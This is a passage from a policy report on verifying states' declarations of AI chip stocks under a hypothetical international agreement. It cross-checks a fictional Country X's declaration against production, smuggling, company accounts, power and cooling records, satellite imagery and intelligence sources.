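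Smaller manufacturers matter more for the number of chips than for computing power. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a 2026 estimate from a newsletter on Chinese technology, gives these totals to date:

| Maker | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 1,250,000 | 701,000 |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 470,000 | 70,500 |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 200,000 | 25,800 |
| Cambricon | 170,000 | 44,000 |
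| Hygon | 160,000 | 26,600 |
| Five others | 195,000 | 36,700 |

The nine smaller makers have produced almost as many chips as Huawei but less than a quarter of the combined computing power. Epoch's sales estimates include Cambricon but not the other eight, so an inspector who relied on them would miss about 160,000 H100e. ChinaTalk gives a 90% range of 560,000 to 1.1 million H100e for all domestic production, mainly because it is unsure how to convert the chips into H100e.

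ChinaTalk considers these figures more reliable than its smuggling estimates because they can come from company reports. Some of the makers plan to sell shares to the public, and their prospectuses could reveal more about revenue and shipments. But ChinaTalk's counts for several smaller firms stop around June 2025, and it left out two firms that had each shipped at least 10,000 chips because it could not find the chips' specifications. Chips that Alibaba's subsidiary makes for Alibaba's own data centers may also not appear as outside sales.

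Company production targets are less reliable than reported shipments. Cambricon aims to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026, about three times ChinaTalk's estimate of its total output so far. Tom's Hardware notes that manufacturing capacity, yields and memory supply could all limit production. Inspectors can use a target to decide which factories to question, but should not add it to the expected stock.

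### Country X's other sources

Country X has one accelerator maker, which imports its memory. The memory vendors' ledgers show that the maker received enough memory for 260,000 chips in time to finish them by 31 December. Factory logs list 10,000 of these as spoiled or unfinished, which leaves 250,000 chips at 0.6 H100e each, or 150,000 H100e. Because the inspectors can't fully confirm that the logs are accurate or that every finished chip stayed in the country, they use a range of 120,000 to 180,000 H100e.

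The smuggling estimate starts from cases involving Country X that add up to 30,000 H100e after discounting doubtful allegations. No local detection rate was available, so the estimate uses Epoch's 25%, which implies that 120,000 H100e were smuggled in total. Detection rates of 60% and 10% would give totals of 50,000 and 300,000 respectively.

| Source | Central estimate (H100e) | Range |
|---|---|---|
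| Foreign vendors | 850,000 | 800,000–900,000 |
| Domestic maker | 150,000 | 120,000–180,000 |
| Smuggling | 120,000 | 50,000–300,000 |
| Total | 1,120,000 | |

The declared total of 1,000,000 chips equals the sum of the central estimates for foreign vendors and the domestic maker, with none left over for smuggled chips. A government that had omitted every smuggled chip would declare about this many. But the declaration could also be complete, because 800,000 chips from the vendors, 150,000 from the domestic maker and 50,000 from smugglers would also total 1,000,000, and each of those numbers is within its range.

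The discrepancy of 120,000 therefore needs an explanation but doesn't prove that the declaration is incomplete. Most of the uncertainty comes from smuggling, and more sales records from honest vendors would do little to reduce it. But a company in Country X that spent tens of millions of dollars on smuggled chips may have recorded them as assets.

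## Company accounts and asset registers

Sales records can show that a company in Country X bought a chip, but not whether the company still has it. The expected stock of 1,120,000 H100e therefore includes chips that their owners have since scrapped, returned or sold abroad. To subtract those, inspectors need the owners' books, which may also list smuggled chips that no honest vendor sold to Country X.

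### Registers and published accounts

A fixed-asset register is a company's internal list of the equipment and buildings it owns. It typically gives each asset's identification number, cost, location, expected useful life and depreciation to date (AccountingTools, *Fixed asset register definition*). Depreciation spreads the cost of equipment over the years a company expects to use it. A $35,000 chip with a six-year life, for example, adds about $5,800 a year to the company's recorded costs.

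The New York State Comptroller requires asset records to include the manufacturer, model and serial number, the vendor's name and address, the floor where the equipment stands, and the date, method and authorization of any disposal. Inspectors could compare a register this detailed with a chip declaration line by line.

Published accounts give only totals in money. They might put the cost of a company's servers at $10 billion without showing how many accelerators that includes. But the asset register has to support the published total, as Patron Accounting's *Fixed Asset Register* explains, and this makes entries harder to delete. If someone removed 1,000 chips that cost $35,000 each, the register would fall $35 million short of the accounts. An auditor might let that pass, because it is only 0.35% of $10 billion. Inspectors should also ask the auditors for copies of the register from earlier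 years, which would still contain anything the company deleted recently.

Registers kept honestly can also have gaps. The consulting firm Kroll lists missing serial numbers, poor records of disposals and transfers, and infrequent physical counts among the common faults in asset registers. Even CoreWeave, a large listed owner of AI chips, acknowledges in its *2025 Annual Report* that it has material weaknesses in its internal control over financial reporting.

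### Testing a declaration against a register

Suppose an operator declares 8,700 accelerators, but its register lists 10,000 purchases and 900 disposals, which leaves 9,100. By matching serial numbers, inspectors can identify the 400 chips that the register lists as in use but the declaration omits, and ask where each one is. If the register gives serial numbers only for whole servers or racks, inspectors will also need the server makers' build logs to identify individual chips, because a single line for a GB300 NVL72 rack represents 72 chips.

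Inspectors also need to check the 900 disposals. If the operator sold a chip, the buyer's register should include it. If the operator scrapped it, the scrap dealer should have a receipt. A faulty chip returned under warranty should appear in the vendor's records, along with the serial number of its replacement. Without that record, inspectors could count both the faulty chip and the new one.

A write-off on its own is weak evidence that a chip is gone. It reduces the chip's value in the accounts, but the chip may still be running, and *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) warns that a state could divert chips by falsely reporting that it had melted them. Full depreciation is also weak evidence. CoreWeave told shareholders that its older Ampere chips, a generation Nvidia introduced in 2020, would keep running alongside newer ones. The company borrows against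 its chips, so it has an interest in describing them as long-lived, but it would also lose rental income if it retired working chips early.

Inspectors can also look for depreciation on equipment that the operator did not declare. If the operator records $2.3 million a year more depreciation than its declared equipment explains, the excess is about what 400 chips would produce at $5,800 a year each. Inspectors need the depreciation schedule for each asset, because total depreciation can change for other reasons. If the operator shortened the assumed life of its 10,000 chips from six years to five, annual depreciation would rise from $58 million to $70 million. An inspector who still assumed six years would wrongly conclude that the operator had 2,000 undeclared chips.

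Revenue provides another test for companies that rent out chips. Epoch AI used it to check its estimate of CoreWeave's fleet, assuming that each Hopper chip earned $2 an hour, each Blackwell earned $3 and customers rented them 80% of the time. The estimate implied revenue of $4.93 billion in 2025, close to the $5.1 billion CoreWeave reported. The match is partly luck, since a 70% rental rate would have given $4.3 billion. Still, the test would probably expose a company that was renting out twice as many chips as it declared.

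### Loans, leases, insurance and tax

Companies increasingly use chips as collateral for loans, so lenders have a reason to know which chips a borrower has and where they are. CoreWeave's filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission describe a loan facility of up to $7.6 billion in which the purchase price of the equipment limits how much the company can borrow. The lenders' files should therefore contain evidence of what CoreWeave bought.

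The borrower may be a company that inspectors don't know about. In March 2026, CoreWeave announced another loan facility, worth up to $8.5 billion, in which a separate company, CoreWeave Compute Acquisition Co. VIII, owns the GPUs and borrows the money, according to Exame's *Como chips de IA viraram lastro para para empréstimos e dívidas bilionárias* (2026). Inspectors could miss these chips if they asked only for the parent company's register, and would count them twice if they added the subsidiary's chips to a total for the whole group. The size of the facility is a poor guide to the number of chips because it is a borrowing limit, and CoreWeave could initially borrow only about $7.5 billion.

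In China, loan documents have already led reporters to restricted chips, such as those in a Gigabyte-built GB300 rack that a company had installed at a Shanghai data center and pledged to a bank. The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* reports that Shanghai Kezhan, another company at the same data center, described a server with Nvidia's Blackwell chips in its documents when it borrowed 90 million yuan in late 2025. Shanghai Kezhan also disclosed 32 servers with H200 chips, or 256 chips if each server held the usual eight, but gave no serial numbers for them.

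Customs records show that Shanghai Kezhan received an $11 million shipment from Malaysia in May 2025 labeled "storage chassis". But the product code was for computing servers, and the price of $264,108 per unit was in the range for servers with Hopper chips. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) recommends comparing financial and customs data in this way, but warns that buyers can evade financial monitoring through shell companies. The Shanghai documents cover only hardware that companies pledged to lenders, so they give a minimum for what the site holds.

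When a company leases chips, it uses hardware that another company owns. Tom's Hardware reports that the Indonesian telecommunications company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison bought 32 racks with 2,304 Blackwell chips, and that a Chinese AI startup rents the computing power. An inspector would not find these chips in the startup's register, and under a rule based on territory they belong in Indonesia's declaration anyway. Asianet Newsable's *AI Debt Has Exploded 4X To Nearly $500 Billion* reports that Oracle is considering having an investor-funded company buy chips and lease them to it. Depending on the contract and the accounting rules, leased equipment can appear in the books of the owner, the user or both, so inspectors need to match serial numbers before adding the owner's and user's chips together.

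Insurance records may reveal sites as well as chips. AccountingTools notes that an asset register can record the insurance on an asset, and the insurer has its own copy of the policy. If a company insures $50 million of computer equipment in a building it declared empty, inspectors should visit the building.

Tax records make hiding chips slightly more expensive. A US company must be able to substantiate the assets behind its depreciation deductions in a tax audit, according to the payroll company Paychex. A company that hides a $35,000 chip from both the tax office and the inspectors loses the deduction, which is worth $7,000 at a 20% tax rate. That may deter a business that is cutting corners, but it would hardly matter to a state that runs the tax office and wants the chips hidden.

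### Estimating chips from published accounts

If inspectors have only published accounts, they can convert the cost of a company's servers into computing power:

*H100e = cost of servers × share spent on accelerator systems ÷ price per H100e*

Suppose a company reports servers that cost $10 billion. If 70% of the money went on accelerator systems at $35,000 per H100e, the company has 200,000 H100e. If the share was between 60% and 80% and the price between $30,000 and $40,000, it has between 150,000 and about 267,000.

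The estimate should use the servers' original cost of $10 billion. After two years of depreciation over a six-year life, the balance sheet could show the same servers at $6.7 billion, which would give an estimate of only 133,000 H100e.

The assumed price depends heavily on when and where the company bought its servers. The table shows what the $7 billion for accelerator systems would buy at different prices, counting a Blackwell chip as 2.5 H100e.

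| Purchase | Price per H100e | H100e for $7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper servers, 2024 | $34,500–44,000 | 159,000–203,000 |
| GB200 racks (Blackwell) | under $20,000 | over 350,000 |
| B300 servers (Blackwell), US, April 2026 | about $27,500 | about 255,000 |
| B300 servers (Blackwell), China, April 2026 | about $50,000 | about 140,000 |

The Hopper prices are Epoch AI's range for the chip alone plus the 38% server premium. Epoch puts the cost of GB200 racks at less than $50,000 per chip, including networking. The B300 figures are based on eight chips per server and on The Next Web's *Nvidia B300 servers sell for $1 million in China* (2026), which puts the price of a server at about $550,000 in the United States and $1 million in China.

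A price of $35,000 per H100e therefore suits a company that bought most of its servers in 2024 but is too high for one that has since bought Blackwells at US prices. If the company in the example had spent half of the $7 billion at $35,000 and half at $20,000, it would have 275,000 H100e, above the top of the original range. Inspectors should apply a separate price to each year's purchases. A company that paid smugglers' prices would have fewer chips than inspectors would otherwise estimate from its spending.

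The 70% share is harder to check. Epoch estimates that Nvidia hardware accounted for about 30% of Microsoft's and Meta's total capital spending in 2024, but that total includes land, buildings and other equipment, so Nvidia's share of server spending would be higher. That share is probably well above 70% at CoreWeave, which does little except rent out AI computing, and could be far below 70% at a bank. Amazon's capital spending is especially hard to interpret because much of it goes to warehouses.

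A reported spending figure can mislead even when the report names the chips. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that Oracle would spend $40 billion on 400,000 GB200 chips for a data center in Abilene, Texas. That is $100,000 per chip, at least twice what Epoch thinks the racks cost per chip. Epoch suggests that the $40 billion may include a later expansion or equipment other than computers. An inspector who divided the $40 billion by $50,000 per chip would have estimated 800,000 chips, twice the reported number.

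### What companies have disclosed

Few companies publish chip counts. CoreWeave reported in its March 2025 IPO filing that it had 250,000 GPUs at the end of 2024, up from 53,000 a year earlier. In its quarterly results for 2025, it gave no chip count, only its data centers' electrical capacity, which reached 850 megawatts by the end of the year. Tesla told investors that it had 120,000 H100e of AI training capacity in September 2025, but did not explain how it converted its chips into that unit.

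Depreciation periods are easier to find than chip counts, but they are a poor guide to when chips will be retired. CoreWeave depreciates its equipment over six years, and Exame notes that newer chips could make it obsolete sooner. Lenders appear fairly optimistic. Kirkland & Ellis, the law firm that advised CoreWeave, reports in *Kirkland Advises CoreWeave on $2.6 Billion Loan Facility* (2026) that the loan runs for about five years, although the customer contracts behind it average about three. The firm describes this as confidence in long-term demand for GPUs. Epoch assumes that CoreWeave retired about half of its mixed 2022 fleet during 2023 but none of the chips it added that year. If other owners do the same, retirements should still be small compared with the fast-growing stock of chips.

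Some Chinese filings name chips that companies hoped to buy. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* describes investment documents, tenders and filings that Bloomberg reviewed in 2025. Nyocor planned 625 servers with about 5,000 H100s, starting with 2,000 chips. By June 2025, only about seven of the 39 planned projects were under construction or had won tenders to supply computing services.

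People familiar with the US investigations doubted that any network could smuggle over 100,000 such chips, according to RCR Wireless News' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs* (2025). US officials thought only about 25,000 restricted chips had reached China. Epoch's later estimate of 466,000 by the end of 2025 makes that doubt less persuasive, but it doesn't show that these projects received any of the chips. Inspectors should use filings like Nyocor's to choose which registers to examine, but should not count the planned chips in the expected stock.

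### Where the books fail

Company accounts work best for listed companies, which have to publish audited figures. In many countries unlisted firms publish much less, and inspectors would need a legal right to see their registers. State and military bodies may publish no accounts at all, and their asset records may be secret. Group accounts often combine figures from several countries. CoreWeave's annual report, for instance, gives a total of 850 megawatts for 43 data centers around the world. Inspectors in Country X would need the local subsidiary's register, or at least the group register sorted by location.

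Deliberate deception is a greater problem. The Next Web reports that many Chinese technology companies arrange their deals to keep Nvidia hardware off their own balance sheets because they fear US sanctions. A company can have a shell company own the chips and pay it for "computing services". The company's asset register would then be accurate but list no accelerators. Large payments for computing that can't be traced to a data center would be a reason to ask for the supplier's books, but a company that expects this could split the payments among several suppliers.

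### Country X's disposals

Inspectors read the registers of the companies that own most of Country X's chips. They subtract chips that owners destroyed, sent abroad or returned to vendors without a replacement, but not chips resold inside the country, because those are still part of the national stock. Buyers, scrap dealers and vendors confirm disposals of 40,000 H100e. Owners have written off another 20,000 without proof of what happened to them, and small firms whose books the inspectors have not seen could have disposed of 20,000 more. The inspectors' central estimate of total disposals is 60,000 H100e, with a range of 40,000 to 80,000.

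Subtracting the discarded chips reduces the expected stock from 1,120,000 to 1,060,000 H100e and halves the discrepancy with the declared 1,000,000. It also weakens the suspicion that Country X left out every smuggled chip. If none of the discarded chips were smuggled, the foreign vendors and the domestic maker now account for only 940,000 H100e, down from the full declared total. On the central estimates, Country X has therefore declared about 60,000 H100e that must have come from somewhere else, and may have left out another 60,000. The ranges are wide enough that it could still have left out all of its smuggled chips, or none.

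## Power, cooling and construction records

Invoices and company books can't settle whether Country X left smuggled chips out of its declaration, because smugglers and their customers can keep chips out of both. But running a chip takes electricity, almost all of which turns into heat, and a building full of accelerators needs large cooling equipment, usually outdoors, to remove that heat.

At a declared site, inspectors can check whether the electricity use fits the number of chips on the list. Elsewhere, they can look for undeclared buildings that use power and shed heat like a data center. The first check is much easier because inspectors know the address and can ask for the meter readings.

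### Converting power into chips

A server with eight H100 chips has a rated maximum of 10.2 kilowatts (kW), but it normally uses less. *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (2024) reports a median of 7.9 kW while one trained an AI model, and 8.4 kW in a stress test. Both figures are about 1 kW per chip, so the usual rule of thumb is 1 kW per H100e, or about 10 megawatts (MW) for 10,000 H100e.

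That rule covers only the servers. Network switches and other computing equipment add about 14%, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. Cooling, lighting and electrical losses add more, which engineers measure with power usage effectiveness (PUE), a site's total power divided by the power its computing equipment uses. Epoch assumes a peak-load PUE of 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies and 1.4 for most others.

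If 10,000 H100s draw 10 MW in their servers, the computing load is about 11.4 MW and the whole site uses between 13.7 and 16 MW. An inspector who divided the utility's meter reading by 1 kW per chip could overcount by up to 6,000 chips. These ratios fit xAI's Colossus data center in Memphis reasonably well. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) puts it at 200,000 chips and about 300 MW, or 1.5 kW per chip.

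A server's rated maximum power is a poor substitute for measurements. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (2025) reports that estimates of training power based on rated maximums were wrong by 27% to 37%, compared with 11.5% for a model fitted to measured servers.

The conversion also changes a great deal from one chip generation to the next. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates the computing capacity of a Google site in Nebraska as each building opens. Subtracting each total from the next gives a figure for each building:

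| Building | Start of operation | Power for computing | H100e | kW per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 79 MW | 40,000 | 2.0 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 79 MW | 48,000 | 1.6 |
| 3 | June 2026 (estimate) | 79 MW | 111,000 | 0.7 |
| 4 | January 2028 (forecast) | 79 MW | 304,000 | 0.26 |

The buildings have the same power capacity, but Epoch assumes that Google fills each one with its newest TPUs. An inspector who knew only that a building in Omaha had 79 MW could not tell whether it held 40,000 H100e or 111,000. This is another reason to require a count of each chip model in the declaration.

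At the largest sites in Epoch AI's catalogue, the ratio varies less. Colossus 2, xAI's newer site, has 946 MW for about 1.1 million H100e, or 0.85 kW each. Amazon's site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has 1,037 MW for 818,000 H100e, or 1.27 kW each. The 1 kW rule would underestimate the number of H100e by 15% at Colossus 2 and overestimate it by 27% at New Carlisle.

Power use also depends on how hard the chips are working. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) gives 72.5 watts for an idle H100 and 695 watts for one under heavy load, so an H100 that was idle half the time and heavily loaded the other half would average about 384 watts. Epoch finds that AI data centers typically average 60% to 80% of their capacity. If capacity is taken as the servers' rated maximum plus 14% for other equipment, that is 0.9 to 1.2 kW per H100, so the 1 kW rule suits a normally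 busy site.

A site that uses little electricity may still hold many chips, because some could be idle. High use is stronger evidence, since a site that uses more electricity than its declared chips would need must be running something that the declaration doesn't explain.

### Testing a declared site

The utility's meter history is the best place to start, because the utility recorded it for billing and the site's operator doesn't control it. Daily readings are more useful than a yearly total, because a sudden rise or fall can show when equipment arrived or left. The IAEA checked South Africa's enrichment records against the plant's electricity use in much the same way.

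Meter readings can also help check that declared chips are real. Suppose a site lists 10,000 H100s but has never used more than 3 MW. The chips may have been idle, or they may be non-working replicas like those alleged in the Super Micro case. Inspectors can ask the operator to run all of them at full load for an hour. Working servers should draw about 10 MW, while replicas would draw almost nothing.

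A utility's records don't include power that a site generates for itself, so inspectors should also ask for records of gas deliveries. In 2024 xAI was offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at its Colossus data center, but aerial photographs showed 35 there by April 2025, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

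Substations, which connect a site to the grid, give another rough check. The local utility had published a capacity of 150 MW for one planned substation at Colossus. The Federation's analyst saw another substation of about the same size in satellite images and inferred that it could also supply about 150 MW. This matched the utility's announcement that xAI expected another 150 MW.

Building and air-quality permits are useful for checking a declaration because companies file them for other purposes. Data centers usually need an air-quality permit for their backup diesel generators, and it lists the number of generators and the capacity of each. Operators often size the generators to carry the site's full load, but Epoch AI warns that some of the largest AI sites now have much less backup, so generator capacity can understate a site's power use. Permits also describe plans, which can change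 before construction.

Satellite images show what a company has built, and when. In April 2025 the developer Khazna announced that the steel structures of its 100 MW data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. An image from 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations, and the steelwork still looked incomplete in August. The Federation of American Scientists acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something different by "steel structures".

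Estimated opening dates affect the expected stock. Epoch estimates that Omaha's third building opened on 30 June 2026 because an image from mid-May showed only minor work left. If a state had a site like this and a reference date of 30 June, an error of a few weeks in the opening date could wrongly add 111,000 H100e to its expected stock or wrongly exclude them.

### Estimating a site from above

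Without a meter, inspectors can estimate a site's power from its cooling equipment. Epoch starts with satellite images detailed enough to count the cooling units and their fans. It then uses a model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to estimate how much heat each unit can remove. Two formulas convert that into chips:

*computing load = heat removed per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead*

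*number of chips = computing load ÷ power per chip, including its share of the servers and network*

The cooling overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies.

One building in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Epoch's model estimates their total capacity at 210.5 MW. A permit lists their water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 MW, within 1% of the model's estimate. But Epoch puts the computing load of each building at the site at only 79 MW. Spare towers, or towers that run below their nominal rating, may explain the difference. An inspector who assumed that all the cooling capacity served computers would have overestimated the load by a factor of more than 2.5.

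Epoch says that actual cooling capacity could be half or double its model's estimate, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. Where Epoch could compare the model's results with another figure, such as a known number of chips, they were between 77% and 118% of that figure. Epoch had adjusted the model partly to fit those figures, so errors at new sites will probably be larger. Its analysis suggests that 80% of its estimates of computing power load are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. For a site that uses 20 MW, most estimates would therefore fall between about 14 and 28 MW, a range too wide to reveal a few thousand undeclared chips.

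Combining several sources gives better estimates. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch had six separate figures for the power of each building, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW. Misidentifying equipment can cause larger errors. Epoch first calculated 1.5 gigawatts (1,500 MW) for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin because it had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. That figure was unrealistic for a building of that size.

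In the last step of the method, when Epoch doesn't know which chips a site holds, it infers them from its own estimates of what the owner had bought by then. If inspectors compared the resulting chip count with sales records, the comparison would be partly circular. Only the power estimate is independent of sales.

Epoch's catalogue covers 96 sites with a combined 15.1 gigawatts of computing load. Epoch estimates that they held 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. The catalogue's share was 15% in November 2025, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, and Koopmanschap and Barten use that figure. So a small research group can find much more by continuing to look.

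Most of the sites in Epoch's catalogue are in the United States, and they average 157 MW each. Epoch says that many data centers under 100 MW are missing and could add up to a significant amount of computing. It finds sites mainly through company announcements, news reports, databases and social media. Coverage is therefore probably worse in countries whose press and permit offices publish little, and worse still where the government wants to hide a site.

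### Searching for undeclared sites

Cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators, and a substation together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory in satellite images. Epoch has found sites by recognizing these features. When the New York Times reported that Amazon had data centers in Mississippi, Epoch's researchers searched the county containing them and recognized buildings like Amazon's in Indiana. They also came across Amazon and Microsoft sites in Ohio while looking for one of Meta's.

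In each of these cases the researchers already knew roughly where to look. The Federation of American Scientists considers ordinary satellite images poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch, because the buildings can look too generic. It suggests thermal images could help. The company SatVu launched a satellite in March 2026 that can distinguish heat sources 3.5 meters across.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes using records from companies that supply specialized data-center equipment. These records could identify a site that a search of overhead images would not find. For example, a company that ordered chillers for a 20 MW load but declared no data center would be worth visiting. The paper also recommends checking declared data centers for hidden rooms, which a search for new buildings would miss.

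Koopmanschap and Barten examined how detection changes with size, using 1 kW per H100e:

| Size | Visible cooling | What else uses power this way |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e (10 MW) | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Roughly 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide, plus smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines |
| 1,000 H100e (1 MW) | Air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals and supermarkets | Thousands of data centers, plus large hotels and cold stores |
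| 100 H100e (0.1 MW) | Ordinary air conditioning; the whole site fits in a 12-meter container | Millions of mid-size businesses in the United States alone |

A 10 MW site stands out because its cooling is unusually large for its building. The site needs only about 2,000 square meters, and 3% of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. At 1 MW the cooling looks normal for the building, and a 0.1 MW site has no distinguishing features visible from outside.

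The evidence for the 10 MW limit comes from a program that Joshua Clymer wrote in 2025 to recognize data centers in satellite images. It identified every data center above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four smaller ones, of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so it is unclear where in that range detection starts to fail. Because the limit rests on this one study, smaller sites may also turn out to be detectable.

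Suppose a program checked 500,000 buildings in a country and wrongly flagged only one in a thousand. Inspectors would have 500 false alarms to rule out, but the draft by Scher and colleagues allows only 20 visits a year. Electricity records would help narrow the list, because a data center's load stays nearly flat day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less power at night. But utilities would have to cooperate, and a site that generates its own power won't appear in their records.

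Cooling isn't always visible at large sites either. According to Epoch, Amazon's standard data center can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips but has no obvious cooling fans outside. Epoch expects this design to become less practical as chips run hotter. All these limits assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, although they think one at the top of that range would be difficult to hide.

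As chips become more efficient, more computing can stay hidden each year below a detection limit stated in megawatts. Pilz and colleagues found that the performance per watt of leading AI supercomputers improved by a factor of 1.34 a year between 2019 and early 2025. With chips like those Epoch assumes for Omaha's third building, 10,000 H100e would need about 7 MW. With those it forecasts for the fourth, they would need only 2.6 MW, which is less than the largest site Clymer's program missed.

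### Whether to track chips instead

Because of these limits, Scher and Thiergart argue that inspectors should put more effort into tracking chips than into searching for data centers. They estimate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, which is too little to reveal a secret site. A state that spread a training run over many sites of this size could house the chips in some of the roughly 500 existing data centers with more than 10 MW, or power the sites with naval reactors.

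They also wrote in 2024 that AI accounted for less than a fifth of data-center power. Inspectors who visited every medium or large data center would mostly find buildings without AI chips, some of which house secret government networks. Fewer than 20 factories make the chips, so inspectors would have far fewer sites to visit if they checked those instead.

The argument is convincing for chips not yet made, because inspectors could follow them from the factory. But by the first declaration, most of the chips that matter have already left the factory. Tracking those chips means relying on sales records, which only narrow Country X's smuggled stock to between 50,000 and 300,000 H100e. Measuring power use is one of the few checks that works regardless of who sold the chips. Scher and Thiergart also recommend monitoring both chips and data centers. Their objection concerns searching for hidden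 sites, which is much harder than checking the meter at a declared one.

### Chips that leave no power record

A chip stored in a warehouse uses no electricity, so no meter, cooling tower or thermal image will reveal it. If 10,000 H100s were plugged in but idle, the chips would draw about 0.7 MW, and the rest of their servers would draw somewhat more. That load could easily pass for ordinary office computers and lighting, and it would barely change a large data center's total power use.

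Power records can support an estimate of the minimum number of chips in use, but not of the maximum number held, because some chips may not be running. This is true of honest owners too, who often have chips waiting to be installed. If a state unplugged working chips shortly before the reference date, older meter readings would reveal the drop in power use. If it had never plugged them in, power records would contain no trace of them, and inspectors would have to rely on delivery records or on witnesses who had seen the chips in storage.

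### Country X's Site 17

A national electricity total would be of little use to inspectors in Country X. The country's declared 1,000,000 H100e would need between 800 and 1,300 MW, at 0.8 to 1.3 kW each. The gap of 60,000 H100e between the declaration and the expected stock would be too small to detect within that range, so the inspectors compare power and chips site by site.

Site 17, one of the 40 large sites, declares 20,000 H100e, which should use about 20 MW. Its computing load, which excludes cooling, averaged 32 MW. The other 12 MW could run 12,000 undeclared H100s, or about 17,000 H100e of chips as efficient as those in Omaha's third building. There are also several innocent explanations:

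| Explanation | How much of the 12 MW it could explain | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary servers, storage or cryptocurrency mining | All | Separate meters for each hall, asset register |
| Older, less efficient AI chips | All | Chip models in the declaration |
| Switches and other network equipment | About 3 MW | Equipment list |
| Wrong allowance for cooling | About 5 MW | Meter on the computing equipment |
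| Chips that left before the reference date | All | Daily readings, disposal records |
| A tenant's chips, declared under another address | All | Serial numbers |

The figure for older chips comes from Omaha's first building. At 2 kW of capacity per H100e, 20,000 H100e would need 40 MW of capacity, and at 80% of that they would draw 32 MW on average. The cooling figure applies only if inspectors calculated the computing load from the site's total power. If they arrived at 32 MW by assuming a PUE of 1.2 when it was really 1.4, the true computing load would be about 27 MW.

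If the declared chips are all H100s, they could draw at most about 29 MW, even with every server running constantly at its rated maximum and other computing equipment adding 14%. Site 17 would then have to be running something else too, possibly ordinary servers. Low utilization doesn't explain the extra power either, because idle chips would leave more than 12 MW unexplained.

Before they visit, inspectors should ask the operator for the chip models, daily meter readings and the load in each hall, then compare its answers with what they find on site. Even if all 12 MW powered undeclared H100s, those 12,000 chips would account for only a fifth of the 60,000 H100e discrepancy.

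## Intelligence and whistleblowers

Power records can't reveal accelerators that nobody has switched on, and a company that buys smuggled chips can keep them out of its books. But people packed those chips, drove them across a border and stacked them in a warehouse. An inspectorate can learn what they know if they come to it directly, or if a state's intelligence agency finds out and passes the information on.

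*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al.) argues that national intelligence agencies should do the spying, because they have decades of practice and an international body allowed to spy would be a new threat to its own members. It notes that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies rather than finding them itself. Countries with weak intelligence services could rely on stronger ones. Under a US-China agreement, for example, a third country could expect each of the two to watch the other closely.

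### Which sources suit chips

| Source | What it can add | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Location of buildings and cooling equipment | Can't show chips in storage |
| Intercepted messages | Orders, prices, shipping instructions | Careful buyers avoid writing things down |
| Spies and defectors | Who ordered a purchase and where it went | Their knowledge may be old or secondhand |
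| Insiders who report to inspectors | Photographs, serial numbers, private ledgers | They risk their jobs or their freedom |
| Chips bought or seized abroad | Who made the parts | Covers only the chips examined |

Commercial analysts already use satellite images to find large data centers, but informants and intercepted messages are better sources for stored or smuggled chips. Chips usually pass through distributors, freight companies, customs brokers and banks. Unlike the vetted officials in a secret missile program, who use secure lines, the staff of these companies use ordinary email and have made no promise to keep a state's secrets. Friling Law's *OFAC And BIS Violations* (2026), a law firm's guide to reporting export violations, lists vendors, freight forwarders, former executives and competitors among those who report.

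Tips have already exposed large shipments. In March 2025, Singapore arrested three people over $390 million worth of AI servers after an anonymous tip, according to *Issue Brief* from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. The brief also reports that an independent firm discovered Huawei's use of dies made by TSMC when it took apart a Huawei chip.

Hiding chips can create new witnesses. Baker and colleagues give the example of a state that puts a data center underwater to hide it from satellites. The state would probably have to hire one of the few companies that have built underwater data centers, and that company's employees would then know about it.

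The chance that someone reports the secret depends heavily on how many people know it. If each person has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does so is 95% with 300 people (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) and 18% with 20. A secret program to train a leading model might involve hundreds of people, since OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google credited 1,254 to Gemini. Storing 5,000 chips in a warehouse takes far fewer people, and a government can choose them for their loyalty. Baker and colleagues expect automation to reduce the number of people needed to develop AI, although somebody would still have to build and maintain the data centers.

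Harack, Trager and colleagues write in *Verification for International AI Governance* that methods a state can use without another country's cooperation are of limited use for checking what that country's computers are calculating. Such methods can show, in broad terms, how a country is investing in chips and power. They are therefore more useful for checking a baseline declaration, which covers how many chips exist, than for checking compliance with later rules on what the chips may do.

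### Iraq in 1991 and 2003

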